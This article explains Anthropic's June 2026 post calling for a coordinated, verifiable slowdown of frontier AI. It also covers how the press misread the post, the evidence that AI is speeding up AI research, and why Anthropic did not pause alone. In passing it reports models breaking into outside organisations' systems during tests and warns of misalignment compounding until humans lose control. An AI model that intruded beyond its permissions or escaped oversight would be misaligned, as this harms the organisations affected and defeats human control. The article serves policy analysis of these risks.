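# Anthropic's June 2026 call for AI arms control among rival developers

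## What did Anthropic ask its rivals to do in June 2026?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude family of AI models. Its main competitors are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google and its parent company Alphabet; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a long post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about how far the company's models had begun to do the work of building new ones. *When AI builds itself* closes with a few paragraphs on slowing the technology down. These made the headlines, but they were narrower and much more conditional than the descriptions of them that followed. News agencies reported a call for a worldwide freeze. On 18 June Gordon Goldstein wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of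 AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that the company was urging its rivals to pursue "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control".

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains such models. A training run is the long computation in which a developer builds a model from data. It uses a great deal of compute, or computing power, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, and each successor does the same. Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the weapons they build or hold, usually with some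 means of checking on one another.

There is no agreed definition of the frontier, and Favaro and Clark did not offer one. The closest numerical threshold is in a separate policy framework from the same month, in which Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That definition was meant for regulation, and the post on slowing down does not use it.

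The post came from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm that the company launched on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). At the launch, Anthropic said the Institute's goal was to tell the world what the company learns about the consequences of AI while building it. The Institute took in three existing teams, which stress-test models, study how people use them, and track their effect on jobs and the economy. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, heads it. Favaro, whom press reports also called the Institute's leader, has a background in arms control, which may explain some of the post's vocabulary. A European Leadership Network biography lists research posts at King's College London and the University of Hamburg, where Favaro studied the impact of emerging technologies on arms control.

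Anthropic (2026) had already raised the idea of slowing down in the Institute's research agenda of 7 May. It asked what "intervention points" would let people slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly improve themselves at great speed, and whether governments or companies should hold that power. It also raised the possibility of a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions in such an event, and of crisis hotlines between companies, like the one between Washington and Moscow. Anthropic posed all of these as questions, but four weeks later it had taken positions on some of them.

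### Three futures

Most of *When AI builds itself* presents evidence that AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026. Favaro and Clark then described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because more data and compute don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. They thought this unlikely, since no capability they could measure had yet levelled off, but even then they expected large changes as existing models spread through the economy. In the second, AI takes over most of the work of AI development while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more, though steps that had not sped up, such as human code review, would limit progress. They wrote that the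 evidence pointed to this future. In the third, AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement. Compute and the discovery of more efficient methods would then set the pace, and people would move mostly to oversight. Favaro and Clark were least certain about alignment in this future. Models might solve problems that human researchers had not, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. But the rare misalignment in today's models might also compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

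The stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, and the two authors said they worried more about the other futures. The case for a slowdown follows fairly directly, since it would secure by agreement the time that a stall would have given anyway.

### The request and its conditions

Under the heading "What should we do?", Favaro and Clark wrote that if people could effectively slow the development of AI, and so gain time to deal with its consequences, that "would likely be a good thing". But they warned that a slowdown that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

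Anthropic thought the world should have the ability "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. Wanting that option did not have to mean wanting to use it yet. In a CNN interview that evening, Clark said the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake, and that one day people "might want that option" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*).

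The post comes closest to a commitment when Favaro and Clark write of Anthropic, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", subject to two conditions. First, frontier developers must have systems to verify that others around the world have really stopped or slowed, and that nobody is using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Second, the other developers at or near the frontier must verifiably slow or pause too. This is an expectation, not a binding promise, and later management could conclude that it had turned out wrong. Favaro and Clark also didn't list the companies that would have to join or say how many were needed. If every developer near the frontier must take part, a single holdout would leave Anthropic free to continue. Otherwise, someone would have to decide how many are enough.

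Favaro and Clark were more specific about what a real pause would require. It would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A deal among American companies alone would not meet this standard, and neither would public pledges, since nobody could check them. "The same conditions" is harder to interpret. It could mean that everyone stops on the same date, which preserves the leader's advantage, or that everyone stops at the same level of capability, which lets the others catch up first. The difference would matter to both the leading company and one a year behind, but Favaro and Clark did not say which they meant.

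They called this an "arms control problem" and thought detection was much harder than with other technologies. Detection is a lower standard than verification, since it only requires noticing that a forbidden activity is going on. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and the inputs have many ordinary uses. The temptation to cheat is also large, since a developer that continues while the rest pause could take the lead. They added that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and "We don't have that long."

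A credible pause would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Favaro and Clark left these three important questions open. The trigger might be a measured capability, the share of research that AI does by itself, or an accident. If the pause is meant to let alignment research catch up, someone must judge when it has caught up before the pause can be lifted, and the people who know most about this are employed by the companies that would profit from starting again. Choosing an adjudicator raises the May agenda's question about governments and companies, which was no closer to being answered in June.

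The two authors acknowledged that one company could pause by itself immediately. They thought this would accomplish much less, because it would change who was in the lead without creating the wider deliberation they found missing.

In their post, Favaro and Clark set out the conditions under which Anthropic would expect to stop work, said that the means of meeting those conditions did not exist, and invited other companies to help work out how to create them. Read literally, the post did not ask OpenAI, Google or anyone else to stop work in June 2026.

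### What Anthropic promised to do next

The post ends with a pledge that the Institute would work with many others to research the systems that a credible slowdown requires, and would "take actions to help build" them. In the coming months, it would bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies to discuss recursive self-improvement and better ways to coordinate, and it would publish the results. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, published the same day as the post, Clark added that the company wanted lawmakers to know about the subject before they began to hear about it in earnest.

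Some of the research followed in September, when the Institute published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposes that the public track how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a developer divides up its compute. Anthropic supplied its own current figures for each. The company also planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to check safety practices and monitor measures of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the plan alongside an essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower race.

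An early result of such access came in November from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But the June conditions require each developer to be able to check the others, and Anthropic withheld this evidence because other developers might read it. This is an awkward start for mutual verification, though an outside body that sees all the evidence and publishes only its verdict might be one way round the problem.

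Anthropic promised to publish the outcome of these conversations, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any account of them, whether a list of participants or a summary of what rivals and officials said. The conversations may well have taken place in private, as talks between competitors and governments often do.

Anthropic's language became more urgent after June. In late July the company disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In a later post on the measures it had taken since, it wrote that the world would benefit from a "verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* described the line as hedged, but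 in June the company had wanted only an option, without setting a date. In November Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On 30 November Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas Favaro and Clark had discussed a pause in developing them.

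### "Global freeze"

Within hours of the June post, The Straits Times ran a story from the news agency AFP under the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), and CNN's wire story used the same phrase. *When AI builds itself* does not contain the word "freeze". Its closest wording is in the passage on the stalled future, which describes what would happen if capabilities were "frozen at today's level" but does not recommend freezing them.

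AFP's reporters correctly quoted the sentence about having the option, but added two things. They opened by linking the proposal to models "beginning to show signs they could escape human control", whereas Favaro and Clark had written that rare misalignment could compound over future generations of models. They also attributed to Anthropic the view that a pause would need several countries, "most notably the United States and China", which is a sensible interpretation, but the post names neither country.

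The articles themselves were mostly closer to Anthropic's post than their headlines were. Isidore wrote for CNN that companies should "consider" slowing or pausing. Reuters' story, which Dawn ran under the blunter title *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026), opens by saying that the company asked labs to consider a "coordinated and verifiable" pause. Reuters also asked OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French developer Mistral whether they would join the call, and none answered immediately. The Irish Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), comes closest to the post because it refers to a plan and goes on to mention a condition, that society is struggling to manage the technology. Axios left slowing down out of its headline and treated the story as one about AI that builds AI. Fortune (2026) highlighted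 the meetings the company planned to hold.

Someone who had seen only the phrase "global freeze" would expect Anthropic to stop training models that month, and would think it hypocritical for continuing. Anyone who had read the post would expect training to continue until the conditions were met, and might instead ask what Anthropic was doing to meet them. Gizmodo also blurred Anthropic's position later that summer, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported an international committee in June with the power to enforce a slowdown. *When AI builds itself* doesn't propose such a committee, and it leaves unanswered the question of who would adjudicate.

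### Goldstein's reading

Goldstein, who writes on emerging technology and international security, quoted the post at length. He accurately reported its central conditions, which were that several developers in several countries accept the same terms and that each be able to verify the others. He agreed with the warning but thought Anthropic had understated both the dangers and the difficulty of controlling them. When he went further than the post on the dangers, he generally said so. Three times he noted that Anthropic "does not discuss" a risk before describing it: self-improving AI that designs new biological and chemical weapons, an innovation cycle that shrinks from months to seconds, and AI systems that communicate in ways people cannot follow. The second risk is hard to reconcile with the post, in which Favaro and Clark emphasize bottlenecks and describe compute as setting the pace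 even in their most extreme scenario.

Elsewhere, Goldstein went beyond the text without saying so when he wrote that the company warned of a breakthrough "perhaps two years away". Favaro and Clark gave no date for recursive self-improvement. Their timeline marks it "20XX?", and they wrote that it was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Goldstein cited no source for the two years. He may have had in mind a forecast that Clark made in May. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, about two and a half years away. Or he may have had in mind the Institute's launch statement, in which Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" over the next two years but didn't say that this would include recursive self-improvement.

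Goldstein also misread one of the measurements when he said the latest Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months before. The figure comes from a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. It measures the gain over the starting code, and the two authors warned against reading it as a real-world speedup.

Goldstein's phrase "arms control" is more defensible than his other errors might suggest. Favaro and Clark used the term only once, for the problem, and proposed no treaty, inspectorate or ceiling of any kind. But if developers in several countries stopped on common terms, with mutual verification and an adjudicator, most people would call the result an arms control regime. Goldstein overstated Anthropic's position by saying it urged others to build the regime, when the company had undertaken to study whether and how one could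 be built. He also didn't mention that arms control is ordinarily an agreement between states, while the parties who verify one another in the June post are companies. Favaro and Clark did not settle whether governments would sign, enforce or merely permit such an arrangement.

Goldstein listed five obstacles and credited Anthropic with acknowledging the first four. Time is short, because earlier verification regimes took decades to build. The history of arms control is a poor guide, because developers can hide training runs. Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to cooperate, because nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the supply chain. Finally, China is unlikely to take part.

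Two of the quotations behind this list were shortened in ways that lose part of their meaning. Goldstein argued that arms control is an inadequate model, and quoted Anthropic as finding "this arms control problem" much more challenging than with other technologies. His ellipsis removes the words that limit the comparison to detection. The original claim is narrower but about as discouraging, because if even noticing a violation is that difficult, proving compliance to a rival's satisfaction can only be harder.

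The chip obstacle is Goldstein's own. He supported it by quoting a sentence by Favaro and Clark about the pace of AI progress depending entirely on the availability of compute. That sentence comes from their forecast of full recursive self-improvement and describes how such a world would work, not an obstacle to a pause. The part he left out says that progress might instead depend on how quickly AI systems discover more efficient ways to train and run models. This weakens his inference, because control over chips would do less to hold back a developer whose systems kept finding ways to manage with fewer of them.

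Goldstein was right that the word "China" never appears in the text. Favaro and Clark wrote of "multiple countries" and "competitive and geopolitical pressures" without saying which countries they meant.

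## How strong is the evidence that AI is starting to build AI?

Favaro and Clark based their case for a slowdown mostly on measurements from inside Anthropic. People have drawn three claims from these measurements. The first is that AI speeds up the work of building AI, the second is that AI capabilities are improving faster than they used to, and the third is that full recursive self-improvement is near. Each claim could be true without the next. Engineers could write code many times faster while models improve at the old rate, because each new gain takes more effort than the last or because chips are scarce. Progress could also speed up for years while people still choose every research direction. The evidence is strong for the first claim and weaker for the second, and the third is mostly a forecast.

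### Engineering

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic counted only lines it could trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically. But the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, since people still decide what the code is for and check the result.

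In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. According to an analysis of Anthropic's figure by a METR researcher (Kwa, 2026), they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI.

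Anthropic says some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but it would be wrong to count that as four years of labour saved, because nobody would have done the work.

Wordier code probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa had heard that the newer models weren't much wordier than the ones they replaced, and concluded that most of the later rise had some other cause.

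Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem of extra code. Favaro and Clark expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

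METR's trial gives a good reason for that caution. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then. In February METR (2026) reported that developers were probably getting a larger speedup than a year before, but that its follow-up experiment gave little evidence of how much larger. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones it helped most. So the slowdown has probably gone, but there is still little reason to trust people's estimates of their own speedup. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, and for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

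The last engineering measure is how often Claude finishes a task. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it assesses. Engineers who have come to trust Claude and check its work less closely would also make fewer corrections, which would raise the score. The kinds of task people give Claude also change over time. These effects are probably too small to account for a 50-point rise, but the 76% figure is less reliable than the trend.

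### Research

Writing code is only part of building a model. Someone must also decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Anthropic tested Claude on several parts of this work.

In the simplest test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and tries to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warned that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it is weak evidence of how much Claude could speed up real training. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and by that measure the improvement over eleven months was very large.

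Goldstein mistook this figure for a speedup of Claude's own code. The mistake matters because a system that had made itself 52 times faster would already be improving itself, which Favaro and Clark said had not yet happened.

A second test gave Claude much more freedom. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measure progress as the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor performs alone and how well the strong model performs when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

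The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, which makes this the most impressive of the June results. But two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. With a clear score to aim at, agents can try many ideas and keep whatever works, but most research questions don't have such a score. The method the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it may work mainly in the test setting.

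The third test comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic reviewed its researchers' January to March 2026 sessions with Claude on open-ended problems and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

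Anthropic chose the moments in this test because the human had gone wrong, so the result does not show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Many alternatives, including fairly ordinary ones, will look better than a move known to be poor. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

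Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher has chosen badly and 20% of the time when the researcher has chosen well. It would win more than half of all cases only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of them. Favaro and Clark said that the test was not a like-for-like comparison with people. The test is stronger evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, since all the models were tested on the same 129 moments.

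### Task time horizons

Anthropic also relied on a public measure from METR. For a large set of tasks, mostly in software, METR estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter and, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent without checking its work.

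According to Favaro and Clark, the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a four-month doubling multiplies it by 8. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. A year later, the best models would reach about 39 hours (one working week) at the slower rate, or 96 hours (more than two working weeks) at the faster rate.

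The two authors illustrated the trend with three models, which had horizons of 4 minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, so growth slowed across these examples rather than accelerating. Three models from one company are too few to settle whether growth is accelerating, so the claim has to rest on METR's wider data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did find that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

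Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. In January 2026 METR had expanded its set of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still small. Nearly all the tasks have clear success criteria, which much research lacks.

### From faster coding to faster research

A large speedup in one part of a job can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

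Suppose building a model takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, making it five times faster at most. Increasing AI's share of the work would help more. If AI made 95% of the work ten times faster, the project would take 14.5 days, nearly seven times faster.

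Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now does part of the reviewing. The company estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website if it had reviewed every change. Such bottlenecks can move or shrink, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup at a given moment but doesn't set a permanent ceiling.

The law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they usually do more of a task when it becomes faster. Kwa used a standard economic model that allows for this. It assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If they then produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other research are easier or harder to substitute for each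 other. But the eightfold increase rules out the case where research needs them in strictly fixed proportions, because then even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code that researchers wrote.

Kwa's central estimate was lower, at about 2.5, because AI code may be wordier or less useful than the code people wrote before. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to around 2. Kwa presented this as a personal view that others at METR disagreed with. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may be writing more code because it has become more fun.

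Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments need compute as well as people. Kwa applied a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress grows with labour raised to the power 0.55. By that rule, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace without more compute, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

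Estimates of that last number vary enormously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that a gain of about 5x would double AI progress, and disputes Anthropic's statement that doubling would need a gain roughly ten times larger than the company had observed. If the observed gain is the fourfold one from the staff survey, Anthropic's figure is about 40x. So people could agree on how much AI helps Anthropic's staff and still disagree about whether AI progress has nearly doubled or hardly changed. Settling that requires looking at how fast the models are improving.

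### Is AI progress accelerating?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but limited evidence that this was speeding up progress in AI capabilities in general. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup.

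Epoch AI had already found an earlier acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was ten months before the preview of Claude Code, and AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Progress can therefore speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, so a faster rise in scores doesn't by itself show what caused it.

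It is also hard to say how steep the line has become. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two ways of reading the company's results up to Mythos Preview. Progress became 1.86 times faster if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times faster if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on one very good model that came out two months after its predecessor.

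In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the confidential version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both "less than 2" and "about 2" fit this evidence, but the first suggests a smaller speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

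The most thorough outside estimate is METR's assessment of Anthropic from November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

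METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Kwa's calculation from code output gave almost the same number for the spring, while METR's estimate was for the autumn. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

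One reason for caution is that the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR's staff suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide between them.

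The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and some of the coverage omitted this condition. AP (2026), for example, reported only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Progress on messier work is harder to measure and may be slower. In November Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

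Even so, AI has more likely than not helped speed up progress at Anthropic. The evidence is stronger than it was in June, when it came from the company itself. It is much less clear whether AI has sped up progress across the whole industry.

### How near is full recursive self-improvement?

Anthropic's closest measure of how far AI still has to go came in September, when it estimated how much of its research and development Claude was doing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how people did each type of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI involvement to work done entirely by AI.

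By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Because Claude both studied and graded the tasks, the exact percentages may be off, but a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is very fast. Under Amdahl's law, people limit the overall pace while they still do a substantial part of the work at their old speed, but that limit weakens quickly as their share gets small.

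OpenAI described a similar position in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also admitted it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

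The main disagreement is about the work people still do. Favaro and Clark conceded that models lag well behind people in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, and that nobody knows whether current training methods can close the gap. But they argued that big new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress without becoming a brilliant researcher. This argument supports the second claim better than the third, because a system that builds its successor alone must also choose its own research direction.

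Sceptics doubted that the step was small. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several of their replies. Many pointed to the gap between an agent that carries out an engineer's requests and one that manages the entire effort. Arun Rao of UCLA expected "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thought shortages of data and compute stood in the way. They replied in the summer, before Anthropic's 26% estimate and METR's assessment. Lorica noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which weakens Barnett's objection for the near term, though not necessarily for the final steps.

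Forecasts from people inside the companies cluster around 2027 and 2028. Clark's estimate of better than 60% by the end of 2028 was for a demanding standard. He told Axios that someone would be able to ask the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". In January Amodei had written that this point might be only one or two years away. OpenAI is aiming for a lower bar than Clark's, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, by March 2028.

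METR's simple forecasting model, which IFP cited, predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project, depicts AI taking over AI research much sooner, during 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic put progress several months ahead of that scenario and had led many people to shorten their forecasts. On a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. But METR attached high uncertainty to its estimate, which covers only one company, and the extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

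That assumption could be wrong even if AI takes over all the research. IFP pointed out that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, because compute runs short or each advance is harder to find than the last. AI would then be building AI, as Favaro and Clark feared, and people would have less control over the process, but progress would not speed up.

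## Why did Anthropic not simply stop on its own?

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to stop training more capable models. In the June post, it conceded that one lab could pause at once, but argued that this would mainly change who was in the lead. That argument assumes that rivals would carry on and that at least some of them would be less careful than Anthropic. It also assumes that Anthropic does more good in the lead than slightly behind it, and that its decision to stop would not change what other developers do.

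### What could one company's pause achieve?

If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would probably carry on, at least at first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) suggested in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow. But no frontier lab had stopped when the letter came out, so its failure is better evidence of how labs respond to appeals than of how they would respond if a leading lab stopped first.

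The assumption that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals is harder to defend. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, pointed out that each lab may believe this about itself and so conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right. Anthropic may well be more careful than most, but outsiders have some reason to doubt that the difference is large, because in July 2026 the public learned that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

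Anthropic has also argued that a careful developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. In September its chief executive made a related point about governments, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei, 2026). These effects would build up gradually, though. A company that stops training new models keeps its existing models, staff and customers, and can go on studying those models. Anthropic would probably lose much of its influence in a two-year pause but not in a six-week one.

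How long Anthropic could stop without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the race. By November, its best model and OpenAI's held the top two places on Epoch AI's index, so its lead may have been short.

The weakest assumption is that nobody would follow, since Anthropic's own history suggests that a leader's example can matter. Within a few months of the company publishing its first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes. But adopting a written policy demands far less of a company than halting training. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied favourably to Amodei's essay in September 2026, though a favourable reply demands even less than a policy.

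OpenAI had already shown that a leading developer can stop for a while. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the company had to pause its own training because its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was responding to a security failure and did not ask anything of its competitors. A more interesting experiment, which nobody has tried yet, would be for the leader to stop for a fixed period, explain why, and invite the others to join before the period ends.

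So Anthropic had a reasonable case against stopping indefinitely, but a weaker one against a short pause, which would carry less risk and might show whether any other developer would follow.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to do much of what it now argues against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued that September, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company built it on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to hold it back until stricter safeguards were in place. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

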